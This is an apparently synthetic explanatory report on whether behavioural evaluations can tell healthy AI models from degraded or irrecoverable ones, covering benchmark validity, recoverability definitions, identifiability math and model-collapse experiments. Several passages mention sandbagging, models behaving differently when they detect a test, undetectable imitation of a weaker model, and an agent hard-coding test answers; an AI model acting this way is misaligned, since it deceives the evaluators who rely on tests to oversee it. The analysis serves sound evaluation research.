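# Can behavioural evaluations distinguish healthy from irrecoverably degraded AI models?

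## What counts as healthy, degraded and irrecoverable, and how scores are normally read

In a behavioural evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks and scores its outputs, leaving the model unchanged. Developers, buyers and governments get much of what they know about a model from these tests, and they commonly take a good result as a sign that the model is sound. But a model can degrade when further training erases a skill or poor training data narrows the range of its outputs. Whether an evaluator can detect such damage from a score, or tell that it is beyond repair, depends a good deal on what one means by "damage" and "repair".

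### Weights, training and three kinds of score

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the strength of each connection a weight. Large models have billions of weights, which together determine how the model responds to an input. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those mistakes, then repeats this an enormous number of times.

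Developers first train a language model, which produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, on a vast body of text. Then they fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller body of data to improve it at some job or change its manner. Along the way they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. They also test the model throughout. Bengio and colleagues report that developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specifications. Developers therefore also use the scores to decide when to stop training, and any problem the tests miss ends up in the product.

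An endpoint metric is a single number that sums up a model at one moment. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of test items that the model gets right. Two less familiar ones are perplexity and predictive entropy, and a small invented example shows how the three can diverge.

Suppose a language model has processed the words "The cat sat on the" and must predict the next one. It gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.25, "floor" 0.125 and "roof" 0.125. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next outputs:

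H = −Σ p log₂ p = (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.125 × 3) + (0.125 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

Two to the power of 1.75 is about 3.4, so the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. If the model, after further training, gives "mat" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other words 0.01, entropy drops to 0.24 bits, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely words.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts an actual text, so lower is better. For a single word, it is one divided by the probability the model gave that word, and for a longer text it is the geometric mean of those values. If the sentence ends in "mat", the original model has a perplexity of 2 on that word and the narrowed model 1.03, so the narrowed model looks better. If it ends in "floor", the original has a perplexity of 8 and the narrowed model 100. Over many such sentences, with the four endings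 in the proportions the original model expected, the original has a perplexity of 3.4 and the narrowed model about 10.

Accuracy is the same for both versions, because both pick "mat" as the most likely word and are right half the time. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that nothing had changed, and one who measured perplexity on sentences about mats would conclude that the model had improved. Low entropy doesn't prove a fault by itself either, since a good model should put nearly all its probability on the right answer when a question has only one.

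For this reason, "degraded" needs a point of comparison. A model is degraded if it is worse than a stated reference model on a stated property, whether or not the usual scores show it. It is healthy, relative to the same reference, if it is no worse on any of the properties being considered. The narrowed model in the example is degraded in variety and unchanged in accuracy. The reference is usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model, but it could also be a sibling trained on cleaner data. Which properties matter depends on the user. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model to read X-ray reports, for example, may not care that the model has lost its ability to use French.

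### From a score to a sound model

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report results on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, as if they were the same thing as general capabilities. Readers usually infer from a good score that the model is good at tasks of that sort, then that it will be good at them in use, and finally that the model is sound. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare this kind of inference to a bridge with several spans, an image they borrow from the theory of psychological testing. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail.

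Using a score to estimate a model's ability on similar tasks assumes that the test tasks are representative. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain when the test is small. If a model answers 80 of 100 randomly drawn questions correctly, its true rate could be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent, within the usual 95 per cent margin, so a test of this size could easily miss a real decline of five points.

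Evidence that Freiesleben and Zezulka collect about ImageNet, an image recognition test, suggests that comparing models is safer than trusting their absolute scores. When researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse but kept their ranking. This gives some support for comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoint, but it is weak evidence about how a healthy model would rank against a damaged copy of itself, because the rebuilt test compared successful designs with one another.

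The same inference also assumes valid scoring, meaning that points are given only for the ability in question. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore earns full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A model can also earn points without the ability by memorising answers. If it was trained on the test questions, it could in principle keep reproducing the answers after the underlying skill had faded.

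Inferring ability in use from ability on such tasks requires two more assumptions. One is full effort, meaning that the model performs as well as it can in the test and behaves there as it would elsewhere. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns that a poorly suited prompt can hide what a model can do, and that a model's behaviour may shift when cues in the input suggest a test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored below their ability, a pattern known as sandbagging. Bad prompting or sandbagging can make a healthy model look degraded, and a poor model can look fine if it behaves well only when tested.

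The other assumption is that the system in use is the same one the evaluator tested. A company that runs a model for customers may store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or introduce a bug in the software around it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that such changes can be hard to detect from aggregate results. It advises evaluators to compare results from a small exploratory set, of as few as two to five items, with published scores. Such a check can catch only large faults. A model whose true accuracy had fallen from 80 to 60 per cent would still get at least four of five items right about a third of the time. When changes like these cause the drop, the original weights may still be intact, and the fix is to correct the software or reload those weights.

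If the tasks are representative, the scoring is valid, the model made its full effort, and nobody has changed the system since, a high score shows that the model currently performs well on the kind of work tested. Concluding that the model is sound requires a further assumption, that a model in bad condition would have scored worse. Freiesleben and Zezulka list five sorts of inference that people draw from benchmark scores, ending with decisions about what to do with a model. None of the five is an inference from a model's performance to its condition.

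According to *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026), a benchmark fails as evidence for an underlying mechanism if a system that lacks the mechanism can pass. The paper addresses ambitious claims about reasoning and autonomous learning, but by the same criterion, a benchmark fails as a test of soundness if an unsound model can pass it. Such models are possible in principle, since networks with different weights can give identical outputs. Only experiments can establish how often they arise in practice and how unsound they are.

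Official reports have become more cautious about evaluation scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute the gap to benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, differences between test conditions and real use, and the impossibility of anticipating every way a model might fail. They also cite a study close to this report's question, in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Companies and governments still base release decisions partly on such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark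 Evaluations*, from January 2026, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The international guidance for evaluators covers how to choose and run a test, but interpreting the results is outside its scope.

### When a model is irrecoverable

Suppose an evaluator does find that a model has declined. Whether anyone can mend it is a separate matter, and the answer means little until someone has fixed five things: a set R of permitted repairs, a budget B, a test T of the property that matters, a threshold τ on that test, and a required probability p. A model with weights θ is recoverable if

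there is a repair r in R, with cost(r) ≤ B, such that Pr[T(r(θ)) ≥ τ] ≥ p.

In words, the condition is that at least one permitted repair within the budget brings the model up to the threshold often enough. The condition uses a probability because repairs involve chance. For example, running the same fine-tuning recipe twice with the examples in a different order produces different weights. A model is irrecoverable if no permitted repair within the budget meets the condition, so the term is always relative to those repairs and that budget rather than an absolute property of the weights.

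Some invented figures for one damaged model show how much depends on the settings.

| Repair | Cost in hours of computing | Chance of reaching 70% accuracy | Chance of reaching 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning | 10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Long fine-tuning | 200 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The same damaged weights can count as recoverable or irrecoverable, depending on the criteria. With a required probability of 0.9, a budget of 10 hours and a threshold of 70 per cent, the model is recoverable. If the threshold rises to 80 per cent, the model is irrecoverable, even with a budget of 200 hours, because its probability of recovery is then only 0.85. Lowering the required probability to 0.8 makes it recoverable with the larger budget. Removing long fine-tuning from the list, perhaps because the developer lacks the data for it, makes it irrecoverable again.

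Published work is open to the same reversals. *Entropy Collapse* (2026) defines an irrecoverable state by a fixed set of interventions, a fixed observation period and a tolerance. It declares collapse only when outputs have little variety, one type of output dominates, and interventions succeed no more often than the tolerance allows. It demonstrates this on a language model repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output, measuring entropy over whole answers sorted into 50 clusters of similar meaning, not over single next words. After 25 rounds, the experimenters added 200 varied prompts, fine-tuned once more and watched for ten rounds. The model "recovered" in three of 20 such trials, a rate of 0.15. This was below the tolerance of 0.20, so the paper declares collapse.

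Yet the same paper gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for that tolerance. At 0.10, a recovery rate of 0.15 would have meant no collapse. Three successes in 20 are also compatible with a true rate of roughly 5 to 36 per cent, a range that includes the cut-off. The paper counts as recovery any single round in which entropy changes by more than 0.05 in either direction, so a further loss of variety would qualify. The demonstration illustrates a relative definition well, but it is weak evidence that this particular model was irrecoverable.

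It is also harder to show that a model is irrecoverable than that it is recoverable. One reliable repair is enough to show that a model can recover, but a verdict of irrecoverable requires every permitted repair to fail, and even then it covers only those repairs. *Entropy Collapse* acknowledges that a system declared collapsed may recover once new interventions become available.

### Four cases

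The test T in the definition need not be the benchmark that developers usually consult. If the two were the same test with the same pass mark, no high-scoring model could be irrecoverable, because doing nothing would count as a successful repair. But T may measure something the usual benchmark leaves out, such as variety of output or plasticity (a network's capacity to learn new things through further training). Then a model can be recoverable or irrecoverable whether its benchmark score is high or low. The most troublesome case is a high-scoring model that is irrecoverable.

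| | Recoverable | Irrecoverable under the same repairs and budget |
|---|---|---|
| **High usual score** | A healthy model, or one with a hidden loss that a repair would undo | A hidden loss that no permitted repair undoes |
| **Low usual score** | A visible loss that a repair would undo, or a healthy model that the test underrates | A visible loss that no permitted repair undoes |

Scores usually measure how well a model behaves with its current weights. Whether the model is recoverable depends on what would happen if someone changed those weights, which a behavioural evaluation holds fixed. Scores and recoverability may still be correlated in practice; perhaps most of the lowest-scoring models are ones that no repair helps. Testing this would require a recovery trial, which applies a fixed repair and measures how far the model recovers.

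An evaluator may pass a model that has declined because its score is high, which harms its users, or write off a model with a low score that a modest repair would have restored, which loses the developer whatever it had invested. A stricter pass mark makes the second mistake more likely, and it does not prevent the first when the test does not measure what the model has lost.

### Repair and replacement

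Restoring a checkpoint from before the degradation is often the right response, but it does not belong in R, the list of permitted repairs, because it replaces the damaged model instead of repairing it. It also does not show whether the damaged weights could have been repaired. If R included it, every model with a good saved copy would count as recoverable, however badly damaged.

Irrecoverability matters most where replacing the model is impossible or costs too much. Sometimes no good copy exists. The damage may predate the earliest checkpoint anyone kept, or the user may have downloaded the model already damaged. Training a new one from scratch is possible in principle, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

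In other cases a good copy exists but lacks something the developer needs to keep. Companies update released models by fine-tuning each version to make the next, which builds up abilities without repeating the original training. If round three damages the model and nobody notices until round nine, going back to the round-two checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since. The developer can pay to rerun the later rounds from that checkpoint if it still has the data and may still use it. Otherwise, it has to repair the damaged model or give up the later learning.

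An archive of checkpoints helps only if the developer can tell which ones are good. If the usual score held steady while the damage set in, the developer can't use it to choose a checkpoint to roll back to.

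## Theory: what a model's outputs can and cannot reveal

If a test gives good and bad checkpoints the same score, measuring that score more precisely won't help tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Let M(A) be model A's result on a test, and let φ(A) be a property of interest, such as whether the model is recoverable. The test identifies the property if any two models that differ in φ must also differ in M. A single pair of models with M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B) proves that the test does not identify φ.

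### When a better test would help

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, apply this definition to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. In one of their examples, two agents each fix a bug and both programs pass every test supplied, but one agent has repaired the algorithm while the other has hard-coded the right answers for the failing cases. The pass rate therefore does not show whether a repair is good. The paper also cites experiments by Seyde and colleagues in which a controller that could only switch fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, though that style of control can do damage on a physical machine.

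Cherep and colleagues recommend adding a test, based on the agent's actions, whose result must differ between agents that differ in the property. This works only if the difference shows up somewhere in what the system does. It does for the bug, since anyone who reads the two programs can see which one is hard-coded.

Choosing the right extra observations matters more than collecting many. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies logic questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. It examines whether a system changes its answer when an edit to the premises changes the correct answer, keeps its answer when an edit is irrelevant, and does both however the answer options are labelled and read off. The researchers wrote seven artificial answering rules, only one of which meets all three conditions. On the original questions alone, all seven look the same, however many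 times the questions are asked. A full set of 36 kinds of observation tells all seven apart, but two kinds are enough to pick out the rule that meets the conditions: one with an edit that changes the correct answer and one with an edit that doesn't.

Luo and colleagues then tested two real language models, which answered 62.0 per cent of the original questions correctly but met a version of the fuller criterion only 32.4 per cent of the time. Part of that gap comes from the definition of the criterion, which a model could meet only where it had also answered the original question correctly. The guarantee about the two observations covers only the seven listed rules, so an unlisted rule could agree with the good one on both observations and still lack the property.

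In some settings, mathematics can cover an infinite family of models instead of a list. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, asked models to report the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the frame. The answer depends on how far the droplet moves in pixels (m), how many millimetres the ruler assigns to a pixel (c) and the frame rate (f). Suppose that a model's report has the form

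report = κ · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂ · f^θ₃,

where κ is a constant. A model that uses all three inputs properly has every exponent equal to 1, and an exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input. If an evaluator relabels the ruler so that c doubles, the report changes by a factor of 2^θ₂. This reveals θ₂ and nothing else. A model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler and a model that always gives the same number both leave their reports unchanged. Making the ruler four times as large instead of twice as large yields θ₂ again. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that n inputs require at least n independent changes, and that any n independent ones are enough.

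The proof assumes that the model's reports follow such a formula. When the researchers tried all three changes on a real vision–language model, its responses to two relabellings of the ruler implied exponents of opposite sign, so no formula of this kind fitted. The theorem is a good guide to designing a test, but its certificate did not apply to that model.

### Two models with the same outputs

In all these cases the systems behave differently on some inputs, and an evaluator who tests those inputs can find the difference. Recoverability can be harder to detect, because two models can give identical outputs for every possible input and still respond differently to further training.

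Take a model that turns a number x into

y = x(1 + ab),

where training can change only the weights a and b. With (a, b) = (0, 0) the model computes y = x. With (1, 0) it also computes y = x. No question put to the two models can separate them, because there is no x for which they disagree.

Now train both towards y = 3x, using the single example x = 1, for which the right output is 3. The loss is half the squared error:

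L = ½(y − 3)² = ½(ab − 2)².

Training by gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and in the opposite direction. The slopes are

∂L/∂a = (ab − 2)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 2)a.

At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so neither weight moves on this step or any later one. A different training example or target wouldn't help, because the slope for a always contains the factor b and the slope for b always contains the factor a.

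At (1, 0) the slope for a is zero, but the slope for b is −2. With a step size of 0.1, b rises from 0 to 0.2, and the output for x = 1 becomes 1 + (1 × 0.2) = 1.2. Because b is no longer zero, the second step also changes a, giving a = 1.036, b = 0.38 and an output of about 1.39. After ten steps the output is 2.85.

A tiny change to its weights makes the first model trainable, even though it looks irrecoverable. If someone changes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.01), the output for x = 1 becomes 1.0001, and training works, although slowly at first.

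| Training steps | Output from (0, 0) | Output from (1, 0) | Output from (0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0001 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 1.004 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Nearly any small change would be enough. Each step multiplies the sum a + b by 1 + 0.1(2 − ab). This factor is greater than one until the model reaches its target, so the sum keeps growing unless it starts at exactly zero. A random change has no chance of making the sum exactly zero.

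The model at (0, 0) is irrecoverable at any budget if gradient descent is the only permitted repair. If a small random change is also permitted beforehand, the model is recoverable when the budget allows enough steps. After a change of the size in the table, it would need more than 20 steps.

The example is a small version of a common way to fine-tune language models. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them, much as ab is added to 1 here. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) notes that setting both matrices to zero gives a zero gradient and halts training. Developers usually set one to zero and fill the other with random numbers. Both starting points give the adapted model exactly the same outputs as the original, but the model can learn only from the second. Because engineers know about this problem and avoid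 it, LoRA shows that the mathematics applies to real models but not that any of them is stuck.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if units in a network are perfect copies of one another, giving the same outputs and receiving the same error signals, they remain copies after every step of ordinary gradient descent. To test this, the researchers trained a network, enlarged it by cloning its units so that its internal activations stayed identical, and trained both versions further. The enlarged network had room to learn more, but under standard training it remained limited to what the small one could represent. Switching to Adam, a popular and more elaborate training algorithm, did not remove this limit.

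In simple networks, a single training step with noise only one-hundredth the size of the gradient was enough to start the escape. Vision transformers, a type of network widely used for images, also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move far. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network freed this way can find solutions as good as those found by a network trained from scratch. If it can't, noise restores only part of the lost plasticity.

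### Testing a frozen model and testing an updated one

For the two-weight models, the limit applies to any test that holds the weights fixed. A longer benchmark or a cleverer prompt only supplies more values of x. Similarly, putting worked examples in a language model's prompt may improve its answers, but it doesn't change the weights.

An evaluator who is allowed to update the models can tell them apart by training a copy of each for one step. Given x = 1, one copy then outputs 1 and the other outputs 1.2. The evaluator still looks only at outputs and doesn't need to understand what a and b do, but the outputs now come after training. In practice, this requires suitable training data and access to the weights, or at least to a service that fine-tunes the model on request. Because it involves training, this test is a small recovery trial rather than a behavioural evaluation.

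The result depends on which update the evaluator tries. An evaluator who tried only gradient descent would conclude that the model at (0, 0) was irrecoverable, although a random change would let it recover. An evaluator who applied the random change but stopped after ten steps would see the output rise only from 1.0001 to 1.004, and might well reach the same conclusion.

Models with identical outputs can also learn at different speeds, even when neither is stuck. Every setting of the form (a, 0) computes y = x, but after one training step its output for x = 1 is 1 + 0.2a², which is 1.8 if a = 2 and only 1.002 if a = 0.1. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) used this effect in larger networks in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*. They moved a network's weights to a distant point with the same loss and then resumed training, which converged faster on several tasks, including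 the recognition of handwritten digits.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

Two networks with identical outputs are an extreme case; more often, the outputs differ but the evaluator cannot detect the difference. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) works out how an evaluator's ability to draw distinctions limits what a test can certify.

In this theory, each agent, whether a model or an evaluator, divides the possible inputs into cells of inputs it cannot tell apart. This division is called a partition, and one partition is at least as fine as another if each of its cells fits inside a cell of the other. An agent's reply can depend on an input only through the cell that contains it.

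Mahran proves two theorems. First, if a model's partition of inputs is at least as fine as the evaluator's, and every question has an acceptable answer, then some way of replying passes every test the evaluator can grade. This is because the model can ignore distinctions the evaluator doesn't draw. Second, if the model lumps together two inputs that have no acceptable answer in common, it gives both the same reply and gets at least one wrong, so an evaluator who asks both will find out. Passing the most demanding test of this kind therefore shows that a model discriminates at least as finely as its evaluator, but puts no upper limit on how finely.

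A worked example in the paper has 20 possible inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge sees only the final answer, so the inputs fall into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution that the judge cannot tell apart. A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass every test this judge can grade, and so can a model that reads only the answer. A third model, which misreads every 8 as a 3, fails as soon as the judge asks about both numbers.

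In the same example, suppose further training destroys the model's ability to tell valid reasoning from flawed but leaves its reading of the final answers intact. The judge's score stays the same. If a second judge who looks only at the reasoning is added, the undamaged model can still pass, but the damaged one must fail on some of the solutions. If the damage instead makes the model confuse 3 with 8, the original judge is enough to detect it. An evaluator can therefore detect a decline only in the distinctions they draw, and a steady score does not show whether the model can still make the others.

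The one-sided bound rests on strong assumptions. The evaluator has to try every relevant input, which Mahran accepts is infeasible. The bound also assumes that the cells have sharp edges, whereas real models confuse some inputs only some of the time. A model's reply must not depend on earlier questions, and if the reply is partly random, the evaluator must control the randomness. Without that control, a model that confuses two inputs could still pass on both with a probability of up to one quarter. Asking about each input m times reduces that probability to at most one quarter to the power m.

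A more serious limitation for language models is that the theory counts copying as telling inputs apart. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word has the finest possible partition, however little it understands. A badly damaged model that can still do this could therefore count as perfectly discriminating. Its mistakes would then be classed as failures of competence, about which the theorems guarantee very little.

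The theory also does not cover recoverability. The models at (0, 0) and (1, 0) both compute y = x, which gives a different output for every input, so they have the same partition, the finest possible, although one can learn and the other can't. Mahran treats a model whose weights have been changed by noise or fine-tuning as a different agent, to which the bound on the unchanged model does not apply. The bound therefore does not rule out tests that update a model before scoring it. It also implies that if a capable model deliberately underperforms by imitating a weaker one exactly, no evaluator can tell from its outputs.

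### When behaviour depends on the test

A related indistinguishability result concerns models whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested. It assumes that the test covers only some of the situations in which people will use the model, that the model can respond to some feature that is more common in the test than elsewhere, and that two of the models under consideration behave identically throughout the test but differently outside it. Under these assumptions, the test cannot distinguish these two models, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't help.

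The conclusion is nearly obvious once stated, but it is interesting because it assumes so little about the model. It holds even if the model has no intentions and no awareness of being tested. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on multiple-choice questions, and as a side effect the model can do arithmetic only when a question includes answer options. It scores as well as before on a multiple-choice benchmark, but if half of its users' arithmetic questions come without options, it fails on that half.

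The gap between test and use also has a limit. If the questions are otherwise alike, the chance of a given behaviour can't differ by more than the frequency of the feature does. Here the options appear in every test question and in half of the real ones, so a model that never fails in the test could fail at most 50 per cent of the time in use. If 90 per cent of real questions had options, it could fail at most 10 per cent of the time. Evaluators can narrow the gap by making the test resemble real use.

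Unlike the two-weight models, the models in this argument have different outputs, so a broader test would reveal the difference. The argument is also about how a model with fixed weights behaves on inputs outside the test, not about whether fine-tuning could restore the lost arithmetic.

### Is exact equivalence too rare to matter?

One objection is that two real networks would hardly ever have identical outputs, and there is good mathematical support for it. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) studies small networks with a single layer of hidden units in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. For almost all settings of the weights, the only other settings that give the same outputs come from reordering the units or flipping their signs, which doesn't affect how the network learns. The exceptions have redundant units and make up a "vanishing minority".

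Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, prove a similar result for deeper networks whose units apply a polynomial, such as z³ + 2z, to their inputs. For a typical polynomial of high enough degree, a network's outputs determine its weights, apart from the order of the units, exactly when no unit is inactive or duplicated. Anyone who knew every output of such a network could in principle deduce its weights, and from those work out how it would respond to any repair and therefore whether it was recoverable.

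That is an exception to the more pessimistic reading of the two-weight example, but it would be hard to use in practice. It requires the exact output for every possible input, whereas a benchmark samples perhaps a few thousand. The networks are also unusual. If the widest layer before the output has ten units, Chang and Hendi's proof requires a polynomial of degree at least 914, though they do not claim that this bound is the lowest possible.

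Many networks in use also allow another kind of weight change that this mathematics excludes. A ReLU unit, one of the most common kinds, outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the total on unchanged when it is positive. Doubling the weights coming into such a unit and halving the ones going out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) treats settings that differ only in this way, or in the order of their units, as equivalent. It adds that if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the outputs.

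Rescaling a network's weights preserves its outputs but can change how it learns. For example, the two-weight model computes y = 2x with weights (1, 1) and with weights (2, 0.5), but one training step towards 3 moves the output to 2.21 in the first case and 2.435 in the second. In networks of this kind, settings that produce the same outputs but different learning speeds are therefore common, while settings that prevent learning completely are rare.

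Rarity among all possible weights may also be a poor guide to what training produces, because training does not pick weights at random. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour redundant settings because they are simpler. When Joudaki and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 40 image tasks in a row, duplicate or inactive units built up in many of them. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who showed how the randomness of ordinary training can pull a network towards settings with identical units. This is consistent with the finding that noise frees cloned networks, because that noise was drawn separately for each weight. The randomness in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples, which affects identical units identically.

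A test can also fail when the two models' outputs are only nearly identical. If a and b both lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the two-weight model's output differs from x by at most one part in ten thousand, so before training an evaluator with ordinary precision could not distinguish it from the model at (1, 0). After ten training steps, its output for x = 1 is still no more than about 1.004, while the model at (1, 0) reaches 2.85. All the settings in this range are therefore irrecoverable with a budget of ten steps. They fill a small square instead of a single point, so it is possible to pick one by accident.

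These replies show that confusable models need not be oddities, but no existence proof can show how common they are among the large models that people use. Suppose that 1,000 damaged models have the same benchmark score and that a certain repair restores 990 of them. The score doesn't determine whether a model is recoverable, but predicting that the repair will work on a model with this score would be right 99 per cent of the time. If the repair restored only 500, that prediction would be no better than a coin toss. Both cases are consistent with every theorem above, and only recovery trials can show which is closer to the truth. The same applies to the narrower claim that models with equal perplexity can be in different states.

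## Experiments with models trained on their own output

Researchers need damaged models with known histories to test whether models with similar scores differ in their chances of recovery. Recursive self-training is a convenient way to make them. Researchers train each new version of a model on text produced by the previous version. Each round is called a generation, and the decline that often follows is called model collapse. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) note in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that some developers deliberately train models on the models' own answers, and that anyone who trains on recent web text does something similar by accident.

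### How rare cases disappear

Suppose each model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one and copies their proportions exactly. A word that makes up 0.1 per cent of the previous model's output appears once in that sample on average, but it has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing at all. If it is missing, the new model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the output has only about a one in 23,000 chance of being missed.

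| Original share of the language | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | practically never | practically never | practically never |

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with probability 1, this idealised process eventually leaves only a single word. Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share of the language. A word that makes up 60 per cent of the language therefore has a 40 per cent chance of eventually vanishing, but rare words usually vanish much sooner. The paper calls the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. Real networks introduce further errors because their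 capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

An average score can easily miss the first losses. If a fact comes up in one test item per thousand, forgetting it lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and a 500-item test more likely than not contains no such item. Perplexity on real text is hardly more sensitive to the first few losses, but it rises clearly once they accumulate. Suppose a word makes up 0.1 per cent of the text, and a model makes it 100 times less likely than it should be and spreads the freed probability over all the other words. The average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by 0.001 × ln 100 = 0.0046, minus about 0.001 for slightly better predictions elsewhere. A perplexity of 30 becomes 30.1. If the same thing happens to 200 such words, which together make up a fifth of the text, perplexity rises to about 63.

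### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tried this on OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, it had a perplexity of 34. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), had the model continue each block, trained the next generation on the continuations and repeated the process. They ran the experiment with five random seeds. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real test articles worsened by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed and blue-tailed jackrabbits.

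An ordinary score on real text was enough to detect this decline. The paper calls the resulting defects irreversible, but its language-model experiments tracked the decline and included no attempt to repair it. In the idealised process, the only reason a lost word cannot return is that no outside text enters the loop, and a developer who still has human text can always add some.

In a second set of runs in the same paper, the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training set, and performance degraded only slightly. According to Sumit and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse does not occur if developers add generated text to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) says that predictions of collapse rest on an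 assumption that is "arguably highly unrealistic", and that under more realistic assumptions the predicted collapse shrinks considerably or disappears.

In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its own output for nine generations and measured perplexity on a Jane Austen novel kept out of the training text. Perplexity rose from about 50 to 437 without real text, but only to 82 when real text made up 10 per cent of the training text in every round. The models given real text also took more training steps, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

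It is less clear how much real data is enough in the long run. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that all past data accumulates, certain standard statistical assumptions hold and each generation's sample is large enough. It also constructs artificial cases that violate the assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* analyses training in which developers mix fresh real data into each generation, and proves that gradually reducing the fraction of fresh real data eventually fails. The theorems don't contradict each other because their set-ups differ, but neither gives a safe percentage of real data for a commercial language model.

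Researchers define collapse differently, and *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Some collapses may also be partly artefacts. Srivastava describes work by Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han, who traced a rapid loss of vocabulary to software that replayed the same random draws in every generation. The rapid loss went away when they changed the random seeds.

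### Scores that improve as a model gets worse

In these experiments perplexity on real text rose as the models declined, but several other scores moved in a direction that looks like progress.

Training on its own output can make a model more certain of its predictions. Software that generates text from a language model often samples only from the most likely next words, up to a set share of the total probability. With that share set at 80 per cent, the predictive entropy of Srivastava's GPT-2 on human text fell over nine generations from the equivalent of a choice among 26.3 equally likely words to a choice among 2.4. Its perplexity on the held-out novel meanwhile rose from about 50 to 2,189.

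Entropy can rise as a model degrades. In another of Srivastava's experiments, where the software could draw any word at its full probability, predictive entropy on human text rose by 0.75 bits over nine generations. By then, the model used 43 per cent fewer different words in samples of equal length, and perplexity was 3.8 times worse. The model had lost rare words, but it also used the most common ones less, with "the" falling from 4.9 to 1.8 per cent of all words. An evaluator who waited for entropy to fall would have missed this decline. This pattern does not prove damage, however, because fine-tuning on human text can also produce it while perplexity improves.

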